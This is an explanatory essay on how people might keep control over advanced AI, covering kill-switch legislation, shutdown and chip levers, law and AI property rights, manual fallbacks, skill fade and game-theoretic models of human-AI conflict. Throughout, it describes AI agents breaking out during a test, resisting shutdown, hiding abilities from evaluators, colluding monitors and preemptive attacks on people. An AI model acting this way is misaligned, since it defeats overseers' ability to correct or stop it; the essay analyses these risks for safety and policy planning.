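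Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that companies would have to keep the ability to refuse new requests, block users, reduce a model's computing power, disable some of its abilities or shut it down. The government could not operate these controls itself, but could order companies to use them. Officials would have to choose a response in proportion to the danger, and could audit or inspect the company afterwards to check that it had obeyed. Companies might also have to move services that relied on the model to a backup or an earlier version.

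The many triggers include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities from monitors, changing its safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its weights. Officials could act on any of these before anyone was hurt.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill would not have covered the attack that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. In that attack, OpenAI's agents broke out during a test, and one of the models involved was unreleased.

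The bill's other limits would leave gaps too. It applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. On a strict reading, a new model would be exempt until it had been on sale long enough to earn that much. Somebody running a stolen copy would have no such revenue, and neither would most people who download an open-weight model.

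The fines could be too small to deter the largest companies. Defying an emergency order would cost $20 million a day, nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a model that earned $500 million a year. But a model that earned $20 billion a year would bring in about $55 million a day, so its owner could pay the fine and still have more money than if it obeyed. However, Anthropic's quick obedience suggests that a company that openly defied the government would risk much more than a fine.

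In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build a kill switch. The companies would decide whether to use it, and no official could order them to. Kennedy tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul blocked it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The bill could still go through the ordinary procedure.

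In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of some powerful models to be able to shut them down. In September 2026, he signed an executive order asking officials and outside experts to reconsider the idea by 16 November. The order did not require a kill switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

The resulting recommendations go further than the vetoed bill. A state shutdown order would take effect at once, though the company could ask a court to suspend it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and withdraw the order once the danger passed. After every order, the state's emergency office would investigate what happened. The state could also limit the use of AI to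 design more powerful AI, according to the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

Developers would have to plan shutdowns with the cloud companies that host their models. Independent experts would regularly test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself elsewhere. The report acknowledges that models already running on outside servers are hard to disable, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

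Legislators could introduce bills based on the recommendations from 7 December, but Congress might override part of them. The FRONTIER Act, another bill in the House, would have barred states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for audits and incident reporting, both of which California wants to expand. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting states keep rules stricter than the federal ones.

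British parliamentarians have proposed amendments that would let the government shut down data centres in an AI emergency. This power would let officials stop a copied or stolen model without knowing who was running it, whereas an order to the model's developer would not stop the copy. But officials would have to know which data centre the model was in, and a British order would have no effect in another country.

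### Objections to kill-switch laws

A government could abuse the power to switch off AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, calls a mandatory switch for any communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he argues that such laws are more likely to be misused than to stop a rogue system. According to the article, Congress considered a similar switch for the internet in 2010 but dropped the idea, partly because of fears for free speech.

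The June order partly supports this worry, since officials withdrew a service from hundreds of millions of people without publishing their evidence. But it also weakens the case for having no law, because the government could already do this under rules written for other purposes. A statute that required evidence, a proportionate response and court review would restrain officials more than the power they used in June did. Kennedy's bill would avoid the danger by giving officials no new power, but then nobody could overrule a company that refused to act.

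Thierer also fears that a legal minimum would create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the government's requirements and doing no more. The problem would be worse if the required switch did not work. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imaginary AI system that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. Lieu's bill requires the company to carry out the shutdown, so a company that was locked out could comply only by cutting the power or disconnecting the machines by hand.

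Supporters answer that companies currently have no duty to keep a switch. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports Lieu's argument that the government needs clear authority and a clear process because powerful systems can "even resist human intervention". In MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says companies should not deploy advanced models without "a reliable off switch". The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that Kennedy told the Senate his own bill was imperfect but necessary.

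Their case is strong for models that run only on the developer's servers, as long as somebody tests the switch. California's plan for regular independent tests would answer much of Thierer's complaint, because a company could not comply just by writing a procedure and filing it away.

It may also be hard to tell when officials should act. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) complain that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a switch, what it would shut off and what would justify it. Lieu's bill defines a loss of control as a risky action that the developer did not intend, according to The Straits Times' *AI ‘kill switch’ Bill floated by US House lawmakers*. Ordinary software often takes such actions. Paul made a similar complaint about Kennedy's bill, asking whether doctors would have to build a switch into programs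 that check prescriptions. He wanted a committee to study the dangers first, but Kennedy rejected that as another delay.

Some vagueness in legal triggers is hard to avoid. Investigators can verify a trigger of 10 deaths, but only after the harm has happened. A rule against systems that hide their abilities would let officials act earlier, but they would have to prove that a system was hiding something, and a capable system might hide it well. Lieu's bill uses both kinds of trigger and asks for a proportionate response, so officials with weak evidence could begin by limiting access.

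Thierer also objects that American law does not govern Chinese systems. Any national law has this limit, so one country's shutdown power can at most stop the systems within its reach.

### What the strong owe the weak

All these powers depend on somebody obeying the order or being forced to. If machines became stronger than every government, people would instead need the law to stop the machines from taking what people own. The philosopher David Hume doubted that law could protect anyone so much weaker than those it had to restrain.

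In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined a species that lived among humans and could reason, but was so inferior in body and mind that it could not resist them. The creatures could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment", however badly people treated them. Hume thought people should treat them gently out of humanity, but would owe them no justice, and that the creatures could own nothing that people chose to take.

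This follows from Hume's view of justice. He thought property rules arose because nearly everyone gains from them. A farmer leaves her neighbour's harvest alone partly because she wants her own left alone. A creature that can neither help nor harm her has nothing to offer in return for her restraint. In Mohseni's bargaining model, dependence and imposed cost would both be zero. The gentle treatment Hume recommends would then be the creature's only protection, just as alignment would be people's only protection from machines that neither needed nor feared them.

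Many philosophers reject Hume's view of what the strong owe the weak. They think a rational being has rights whether or not it can defend them. The law in most countries partly reflects this view, since it protects babies and severely disabled people who could never retaliate. But other people enforce those protections, and they are strong enough to do it and care about the result. These philosophers may be right that machines would be obliged to respect people's rights, but their argument gives no reason to expect that machines would do so.

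The Cherokee had a good legal case against a stronger neighbour. They had a written constitution and treaties with the United States. When Georgia tried to impose its laws on their territory, the Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that those laws had no force there. Neither Georgia nor President Andrew Jackson wanted to carry out the ruling. In 1838 soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokee to move west of the Mississippi, and thousands died.

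Hume also gave a more encouraging example. He wrote that men in many nations had denied women any property and, when united, were strong enough to keep doing so, but that women were commonly able to break up the men's alliance and share in their rights. This was far too optimistic for 1751, when an English wife's belongings generally became her husband's. But women later won property rights and the vote from all-male parliaments, whose members had personal ties to women and relied on their work. If stronger machines disagreed with one another, people might also find allies among them.

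### One law for people and machines

The economist Robin Hanson thinks shared law would protect people better than trying to give machines the right values. In his blog post *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he asks readers to imagine moving to another country. They would probably look for a place where they could earn a living, buy what they needed and not fear robbery, rather than study a survey of its inhabitants' values. Hanson would judge robots the same way, so he would welcome very capable ones as long as they kept the law.

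Hanson thinks that if robots became vastly more capable than people, people would be like pensioners who retire abroad. They would have little work to sell, but they could live on what they owned if the robots respected their property. This would require the robots to settle disputes with people under the same law they used among themselves.

In Hanson's argument, machines enforce the law once people are too weak to do so. They would have a reason to protect human property if taking it put their own at risk. Suppose many machines together own 99 units of wealth and people own 1. If the machines seized that unit and shared it out, each would become about 1 per cent richer. But each would also have seen that the law no longer protected everyone. If this raised a machine's chance of losing all its wealth by more than one percentage point, it could expect to lose more than it gained.

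The argument works only if there are many machines with different interests. A single dominant system would have no rivals to make peace with, and neither would millions of copies that shared one goal. The argument also assumes that machines could not rob people without making their own property less safe. In the American South before the Civil War, planters respected one another's property and contracts for generations under laws that treated enslaved people as property. The planters had little fear of losing their own rights, because everyone knew which group the law excluded. Machines could similarly respect one another's property while denying people the same protection.

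Pensioners have protections that humans might lack once machines out-think them. Pensioners vote, they have working-age children and grandchildren, and the workers who support them expect to grow old themselves, whereas machines would not expect to become human.

People might also lose their property without anyone breaking the law. Skilled salesmen already persuade some elderly people to sign away their savings. A judge can cancel such a contract if she recognises that somebody took unfair advantage, but she might not recognise a trick by a machine that can also out-think her. Over many years, valid contracts could transfer most of what people owned to machines.

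Hanson's argument is most convincing if machines grow powerful gradually in an economy where human law already settles who owns what. By then a machine's wealth might consist of shares, contracts and patents that had value only because others accepted the law behind them. Replacing that law would be difficult, and removing its protection from human property alone might cause disputes that outweighed the gains. This difficulty would protect people for a while, but it would shrink if machines could agree on new rules quickly.

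### Giving AI systems something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them. They argue that these rights would make people safer, and set aside whether machines deserve them. Matthew Barnett's similar proposal, described earlier, is based on much the same hope that trade would be more attractive than war.

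In a world where AI systems had goals of their own and no rights, people could switch off or retrain any system they distrusted, so a capable system would have a reason to disarm people before that happened. People could foresee this, which would give them a reason to attack first. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*: each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

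Suppose peace is worth 2 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth 3 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and if both attack, each gets 1. A side that expects peace can get 3 instead of 2 by attacking, and a side that expects an attack can get 1 instead of 0. So both attack, and each gets 1.

Now suppose the two sides can trade, and that trade is worth another 2 to each for as long as peace lasts. Peace is then worth 4 to each side, more than the 3 from a surprise attack, so neither side wants to attack if it expects the other to keep the peace. Trade therefore makes peace possible even between sides that don't care about each other, though it doesn't guarantee peace, because a side that expects an attack should still strike first.

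Salib and Goldstein think the kind of legal rights AI systems have matters for human safety. Laws against needless cruelty to AI systems, like those that protect some animals, would do little for human safety because they would give neither side anything to gain from the other. Contracts give both sides something to gain, and the two can start with small exchanges that require little trust. Companies already have the legal rights this would require, although they are not human.

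At first, people would enforce these contracts through their own courts. The machines would have to trust judges to rule against humans who cheated them, and trust later parliaments not to repeal their rights as soon as those rights became inconvenient. People could build that trust by upholding the machines' rights in small cases.

Owning property could also make machines easier to govern. Anthropic obeyed the June order partly because it had a lot to lose, but a court cannot collect a fine from an AI system that owns nothing. A system with $10 million in a bank that obeyed court orders would have a reason not to break a contract for a $1 million gain.

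But a system that could spend the $10 million freely might buy generators, chips and robots. It would then depend less on people and be less vulnerable to them. The property right that gave courts power over the machine would also help it escape every other form of human control.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument may not hold for the most capable systems. If machines could do everything without people and defeat them with few losses, they would gain almost nothing from trade and risk almost nothing by attacking. Human courts could no longer enforce the contracts either. In the example, if trade were worth 0.5 to the machines instead of 2, peace would bring them 2.5 and a surprise attack would still bring them 3. Rights to own and trade could therefore keep the peace while people still had something to offer, and perhaps give people more time to solve alignment.

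### The five questions for law

Human law is of little use to machines unless they own property or do business under it. It matters more as a constraint on them, because it binds the people they rely on. A court can order a bank to freeze an account, a landlord to end a lease or a cloud company to stop a program, even if the machine rejects the court's authority. Such orders work only while the machine needs those services, so they will have less effect as machines come to rely less on people.

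A company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another. The June order was unusual because one government had authority over the only company that could withdraw the models for everyone. If developers in several countries had similar models, users cut off by one government's order would switch to a model from another country.

People don't need AI to issue a court order, freeze an account or send police to a building. But they may need it to prove what a model has done, especially if the only record is millions of lines of messages written by other machines. Judges and officials might also come to rely on AI to read evidence and draft decisions. A company, or a system acting through one, could then use better AI than the court's to overwhelm it with plausible objections.

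The law's speed depends mainly on whether officials know whom to order. In June they did, and the models were gone within hours. Officials would often learn of an incident from the company, and Lieu's bill gives companies 15 days to report one. If that period had applied in July, starting on the 20th, when OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible, the report would have been due on 4 August, six days after OpenAI shut down the last version involved. California's experts want serious incidents reported within 48 hours, or within 24 if a catastrophe may be imminent. They also want orders to take effect before a court reviews them, which would avoid the delay that makes it hard to cut off a data centre's electricity lawfully.

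Officials in June were willing to act on evidence that the company considered trivial. They might be less willing to act against a model that ran their own ministries. Members of Congress who called the July attack an emergency had not passed a law about it by early December. A government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes or labour might also be slower to use such a law on their behalf, and quicker to use it against the AI systems its opponents relied on. Judges can prevent this only if officials still obey them.

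## Choosing which levers to protect, and keeping them usable

Every lever has a weak point. Judges, for example, need officials who will obey them. Protecting all the levers equally would waste money, because some will fail sooner than others and some work only if another lever does. Even a well-protected lever may fail in an emergency if nobody has practised using it.

### How the levers compare

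The upper part of the table gives answers to the five questions for each lever as of late 2026. The last three rows are rougher judgements of how much each lever would help against hostile machines, indifferent machines, and a few people whose machines obey them.

| | Shutdown | Electricity | Chips | Labour | Numbers | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do machines need it or fear it? | Fear it if it would interrupt their goals | Need it completely | Need them completely | Need it for now | Hardly, though rulers do | Only through people and companies they rely on |
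| Can they get it elsewhere? | Can escape it once somebody copies the weights | Yes, from private plants or at small sites | Not for years, but they may learn to need fewer | Yes, by hiring other people, and later from robots | Rulers can, once machines replace officials and soldiers | Can often escape it by moving abroad |
| Can people use it without the machines' help? | Yes, by hand, but noticing the problem may take AI | Yes, but finding the right building may take AI | Mostly, but spotting forbidden training may take AI | Yes, if organisers have messaging they can trust | Yes, if people can find out what is happening | Yes, but gathering evidence may take AI |
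| Can they use it in time? | Within hours of finding the system | In days, or in hours with access to the building | Only if they start years ahead | In days or weeks for technicians, years for miners | In days against a coup, perhaps never against a slow loss of influence | Within hours if they know whom to order |
| Would its holders use it? | Less likely for a profitable product | Doubtful without a fallback | Doubtful, since they profit from sales | Only if somebody organises and pays them | Doubtful unless they are already organised | Yes in June 2026, less likely once ministries rely on AI |
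| Hostile machines | Strong until they spread | Moderate | Strong if early | Moderate and shrinking | Weak | Weak on its own |
| Indifferent machines | Strong until they spread | Moderate | Strong if early | Moderate and shrinking | Weak | Moderate while they do business under it |
| A few people with obedient machines | Weak, because they hold the switch | Depends on who holds it | Weak for almost everyone | Strong until robots replace it | Strong until machines can govern and police | Strong while officials obey the courts |

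Shutdown could fail first, because copying a model's weights out of the developer's reach may take only minutes. Control of electricity weakens each time a company builds a private power plant. Human labour will lose its power as robots improve, and then so will people's strength in numbers, as machines take over the work of officials, soldiers and police. Control of the chip supply should last longest, because a rival would need years to build the factories. A cap on computing power would lose its effect sooner.

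The levers also support one another. If a model's weights escape, the number of copies that can run depends on who has chips. Crews can cut power to the large sites if someone tells them where the sites are. The law can authorize an order to cut the power, but technicians or police have to carry it out. None of them will act until someone notices a problem, and slow detection was the main cause of delay in the Hugging Face incident.

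No lever is strong in all three futures. Switches and chip controls are most useful against machines and least useful against the people who hold those controls. Labour, numbers and courts are best at protecting people from other people. Fallbacks help in all three futures. A hospital that can run its wards without AI can keep treating patients after it switches off a hostile system, or if an indifferent one abandons hospital work for something it values more. It can also refuse the demands of an owner who threatens to withdraw the system.

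The most urgent job is therefore to secure the weights and improve monitoring, because people could lose that lever in an afternoon and never get it back. Chip tracking also has to start now, since it takes years to have an effect. Fallbacks deserve funding whatever happens. Independent courts and unions matter more as the other levers get stronger, because those levers also give more power to whoever holds them.

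### Mohseni's six recommendations

Mohseni uses the bargaining model to recommend six things that people should do while they still have leverage:

1. Monitor how much AI depends on people, as well as how capable it is.
2. Preserve people's ability to impose costs on AI if bargaining fails.
3. Build devices that commit AI to future terms while people can still halt its development.
4. Do not make the decision to halt AI depend only on its capability.
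5. Make the expected penalty for a misaligned version at least as large as the share of resources that aligned versions leave to people, and choose monitors from outside the AI population they monitor.
6. Treat control of computing as a question of who benefits, as well as a question of safety.

Dependence needs monitoring because it can end as soon as a substitute appears. Mohseni gives the example of mitochondria, which do essential work in nearly all complex cells. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* acquired another way to get that work done, and then lost its mitochondrion.

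The advice about halting addresses the problem, described earlier, that capable systems may hide their ability so that people let them run. Suppose continuing to run is worth 100 to such a system, and evaluators catch nine in ten systems that hide their ability. By Mohseni's formula, hiding still benefits the system if it gives up less than 10 in value to do so. Officials could also consider facts that a system cannot disguise just by doing badly on a test, such as how many chips it uses, whether copies of its weights exist elsewhere and whether it controls its own power supply.

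The choice of monitors can matter as much as the size of the penalty. In the earlier example, monitors who caught half of the misaligned versions had to take at least 40 per cent of what each one held. Suppose they take twice that, 80 per cent, but people recruit them from the same AI population. Some of the monitors will then be misaligned and will catch nobody. By Mohseni's formula, misaligned versions will die out if they make up less than half the population, but take over if they make up more than half.

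### Who holds the levers, and how much AI still needs people

People can put this advice into practice in six steps: list who holds each lever, measure how much AI's inputs still depend on people, keep a way to use each lever without relying on the systems it must stop, make it easier to use, rehearse using it, and review the result.

The list should name the person who can physically act, a deputy, and whoever has the authority to give the order. It is often unclear who has that authority. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper on resilience, notes that firefighters are clearly allowed to cut the power to a burning building to protect themselves, but that cutting the power to a data centre because an agent inside it seems to be disrupting the city would be much more complicated. Emergency managers already benefit from knowing where local factories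 keep dangerous chemicals, and Jackson suggests that they also learn where companies are using AI that could affect others. Unless responders and local AI companies have prepared together, he warns, working out what to switch off could be "impossible on any disaster-relevant timeline".

A hostile system could also use a list of lever holders to choose whom to deceive, bribe or hack. Whoever keeps the list should therefore store it on paper or on a computer with no network connection.

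Measuring dependence means estimating, for each input, how much output would be lost if people stopped work and how soon. A data-centre operator could test this by keeping technicians out of one hall for a month. If the hall's output fell by 3 per cent in one year's test and by 1 per cent two years later, the data centre's short-term dependence on technicians would have fallen by two thirds, even if none had lost a job. Chip factories and power stations could record what share of repairs machines complete without human help. The trend would matter more than any single figure, because it would show when a lever was about to stop working.

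### Ukraine's power cut of December 2015

The 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid shows why people need a way to act that bypasses the control system. On the afternoon of 23 December, intruders took over the control software of three regional electricity companies within about half an hour and cut off roughly 225,000 customers. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (SANS and E-ISAC, 2016) explains that the intruders caused the blackout by using the companies' own controls to open circuit breakers, and that malicious software only helped them get in and delay repairs.

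The intruders had also planned to obstruct the recovery. They erased files on operators' computers, ruined devices that carried commands to the substations, and made thousands of calls to one company's call centre so that customers could not report outages. They also cut off backup power to a telephone exchange, which made it hard for responders to communicate, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Ukraine 2015* (2025).

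Operators took the control software offline, sent engineers to work the substations by hand, and restored power within six hours. They could do this because the substations still had manual controls from Soviet times (Behr and Sobczak, 2016, *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense*). A company that had modernised more thoroughly might have had no manual controls to fall back on.

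The control systems took much longer to recover. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the American government's account, reports that the companies were still operating under constraints about two months later. It advises companies to practise running or shutting down their equipment safely while assuming that the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process", an assumption that anyone planning for a hostile AI should also make.

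This evidence is encouraging but small in scale. SANS and E-ISAC rate the blackout's impact on Ukraine's power system as low, because it affected few of the country's customers and lasted only hours. The intruders also could not follow the engineers to the substations. Neither could a hostile AI system without robots, but it might send the engineers false instructions. Crews therefore need printed diagrams, radios that work without the internet, and a way to confirm who is giving the orders. A data centre similarly needs a breaker that staff can reach and open without using the management software.

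### How unused skills fade

Manual controls are useless if nobody knows how to work them. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies to AI agents. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about the current situation, so they are least prepared when the system fails and they have to take over.

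The most discussed recent evidence comes from a study of doctors who look for growths called adenomas during colonoscopies (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). After AI assistance became routine, doctors working without it found an adenoma in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before. The doctors may have lost some skill, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists reasons for doubt. The study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they have. The number of adenomas found per examination also did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become less skilled.

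Evidence from aviation is stronger. Pilots who rely on automation keep most of their ability to handle the controls, but they get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Those are the skills an operator would need after switching off an AI system. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew a manual landing approach. An experienced pilot who has not flown by hand for a year may therefore be a poor fallback.

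None of these studies shows how fast an operator's skills would fade after AI took over the routine work. The rate probably differs from job to job, so each organisation would have to test its own staff. People who start a job after AI arrives may never learn the skills. *AI Debris* (2026) points out that removing the AI does not bring the lost ability back. The organisation may have too few skilled staff left, or those who remain may no longer trust their own judgement.

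### What a fallback costs

Some industries already pay people to stay in practice. To keep an active licence, an American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short has to complete 40 hours of supervised work before returning. Seven 8-hour shifts come to 56 hours, about 11 per cent of a full-time quarter. At that rate, an electricity company that wanted 20 people ready to run its substations by hand would need to pay for practice time equal to about two full-time jobs, and maintain the manual controls.

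Gan and Gan model why organisations might stop paying for practice. In their model, people and an automated checker look for errors together, the checker is sometimes unavailable, and human skill fades without practice or training. The organisation bears the full cost of every missed error, so it has no incentive to be careless.

| Quality of the checker | Errors found while it works | Errors found when it first fails | Errors found ten periods later |
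|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| High | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In the simulation, the organisation with the best checker finds almost every error on a normal day but misses nearly four in five when the checker first fails. This happens because an extra hour of practice prevents very few errors while the checker works well, so the organisation stops paying for it. A period in the simulation could stand for any length of time.

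A rule could require the organisation to keep enough skill to find at least half the errors without the checker. In the model, this would not raise costs with the low- or medium-quality checker, but would raise them by about 15 per cent with the best one. An organisation that bears only 30 per cent of the harm from its errors has less reason to keep skilled staff. With the medium-quality checker, it would find 23 per cent of errors when the checker first failed, instead of 50 per cent. Companies whose mistakes mostly hurt other people are therefore the most likely to need such a rule.

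Promising to retrain staff in an emergency is no substitute for keeping them in practice. Suppose staff lose 10 per cent of their ability each month without practice, and retraining takes four months to take effect. To be good enough in each of those months, they must start with about 37 per cent more ability than they need. An easier emergency measure is to accept more false alarms. If staff in the organisation with the best checker stopped 20 per cent of harmless cases instead of 5 per cent, they would find about 51 per cent of errors when the checker first failed, instead of 21.5 per cent.

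Keeping a fallback usable can also reduce output every day. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) considers a firm whose worker does a job less well than the AI. Keeping the worker involved lowers output now but builds the skill the firm will need when the AI fails.

People can also make a lever less disruptive to use by making it more precise. Jackson recommends that data centres develop ways to identify and stop one customer's AI without shutting down everyone else's work. This is difficult today because one misbehaving system is hard to pick out among other customers' activity. Hospitals and banks that use the same data centre would have less reason to oppose a shutdown if it left their systems running.

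### Why companies might pay for resilience

Competition pushes companies to drop fallbacks, but Jackson thinks it could also reward those that keep them. He expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life, so the companies and countries that do best will be those that gain the most from AI after subtracting the damage from accidents. When benefits and damage are nearly equal, a small advantage in resilience can outweigh a long head start. In an invented example, AI brings a leading country 100 units of benefit and 98 units of damage a year, for a net gain of 2. A second country starts ten years later but suffers 5 per cent less damage, so it gains 6.9 units a year and catches up in total net benefit about four years after it starts.

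Jackson proposes measures at every level of society. A person who lets an agent manage their money can keep a second account that the agent cannot reach. Companies can limit how many orders an agent may place in an hour. Infrastructure operators can keep manual controls or other ways to run the service without AI, and local governments can prepare emergency communications that do not rely on it. National governments can use liability and insurance rules to make preparation worthwhile. Most of these measures work whether an accident, a criminal or a rogue system caused the trouble, so people can act before they know the cause.

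A company may still hesitate to spend money on protection if a careless supplier could bring it down anyway. Each company then waits for the others. In such cases Jackson suggests that businesses work together, or that regional or national governments take the lead.

Jackson deliberately focuses on damage short of catastrophe. His measures would limit many accidents and give people practice using levers, but they are not designed to stop a machine that studies the defences and waits until they are weak.

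### Finding out whether a fallback has failed

A fallback can fail for years without anyone noticing, because nobody relies on it while the AI works. The organisation may still plan for experienced staff to take over, and those staff may perform very well with AI help. In 2013 the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots practise flying by hand. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator was poorly placed to tell how often pilots did so.

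The remedy is to test people without the AI. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors among sound cases, and counting false alarms as well as misses so that nobody can pass by rejecting everything. About 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would be enough to distinguish a team that finds half the errors from one that finds 90 per cent, but not to detect a small decline between tests. The planted errors should resemble the ones people would face in an emergency. If a checker fails because the work has changed, staff will see unfamiliar cases, and a test made of old ones will overstate how well they would do.

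The checker needs testing on new cases too. It may keep giving confident answers after it has stopped catching errors, and people who have learned to trust it may not notice.

Rehearsals should run from the first warning until somebody has opened a breaker and staff are keeping the service going by hand. In a useful exercise, organisers would remove one key person without notice, disable the usual messaging service and time each step. SANS and E-ISAC advise electricity companies to practise cutting remote access quickly, and to vary the scenario because attackers adapt. An AI system might also adapt if it could read the exercise reports, so organisers should withhold some details from it.

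Reviewers can then check at least once a year whether the levers still work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how growing dependence on AI might end in a permanent loss of control. People transfer important decisions to AI, lose meaningful influence, and finally lose any realistic way to regain it. Delegating decisions does not make this inevitable, because people may still have the right to decide, a replacement for the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Reviewers could check for all three in each essential service. A hospital board's legal right to cancel its AI contract is of little use if no other system or staff could do the work.

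### Whether threats make conflict likelier

Levers that can hurt machines may provoke them. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a standard theory of war to AI with broadly human abilities. War harms both sides, so there is usually a peaceful bargain that both would prefer. Goldstein argues that people and AI systems would be especially likely to miss that bargain. They could misjudge each other's strength because AI capabilities are hard to measure, and sudden jumps in those capabilities would make it hard for either side to commit to a bargain.

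*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the danger as a simple game related to the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. In that game, conflict is the only stable outcome if the AI would do at least as well by fighting people who trusted it as by cooperating with them.

A lever reduces what the AI can expect from fighting, but it also gives the AI a reason to fear that people will act first. Suppose the AI values being left to run in peace at 10 and expects 6 from fighting. If shutdown is worth 0 to it, the AI will cooperate only when it thinks the chance of being left alone is above 60 per cent. If shutdown is a pause from which it might return, worth 4 to it, that chance only has to be above about 33 per cent. Keeping a system's weights after shutting it down could therefore make peace more likely, provided nobody can steal them.

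People can also choose levers that give neither side a reason to move first. If the AI could disable a software switch by surprise, people would have a reason to use the switch early, and the AI would have a reason to attack it early. Manual controls at hundreds of sites would survive a surprise attack, so people would not need to act early. Fallbacks make the AI easier to switch off, but they threaten it less directly.

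Promises might help, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make binding commitments can cause conflict as well as prevent it. Two sides might rush to commit to incompatible threats, each hoping the other would back down. Publishing rules early about what would lead to a shutdown and how a system could return to service would be safer than making threats during a crisis.

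Goldstein's proposals for reducing the risk of war include measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, and letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions. A cap would require control over chips, so it may depend on humans keeping that lever. Political participation might give AI systems less reason to fight, but it could also give them a say over the levers meant to restrain them.

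### Other reasons to doubt the effort

Protecting levers can also strengthen people who would misuse them. Dividing control would reduce this danger. Suppose each of three bodies has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to misuse a switch and an 80 per cent chance of being willing to use it when needed. If any two must agree before the switch is used, the chance of misuse falls to 2.8 per cent and the chance of proper use rises to about 90 per cent. This works only if the three decide independently. Three agencies that answer to the same president would offer little more protection than one. Reaching a second body also takes time, so one official might be allowed to order a short pause, while two would have to approve anything longer.

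Preparation might also make people overconfident. A government that had rehearsed a shutdown might allow systems it would otherwise have banned. But a successful drill on a cooperative system is good evidence only that staff can handle an accident, and weak evidence that they could defeat a more capable system that resists. Publishing the results of failed tests, and restricting systems whose operators cannot pass, would reduce this risk but not remove it, because nobody can rehearse against a machine more capable than any that exists.

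Some people would rather spend the effort on alignment, or on preventing anyone from building such machines. Mohseni agrees that leverage cannot replace alignment, but argues that leverage gives people time to develop ways of verifying alignment, enforcing commitments and giving AI limited goals. Protecting levers also overlaps with both alternatives, because a ban on building more powerful systems would need chip controls, inspectors and laws, and alignment researchers need to be able to stop and correct a system that turns out badly. Hospitals and electricity companies can train their own staff without taking researchers away from alignment.

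The choice is harder when both jobs need the same money or experts. If machines might stop needing people within a few years, new manual controls at power stations could arrive too late, and the money would be better spent on securing model weights and preparing to halt development. If that is decades away, trained staff and working fallbacks could protect people for much longer. Since nobody knows which is true, it makes sense to start with measures that help in both cases, such as better monitoring and a register of chips.
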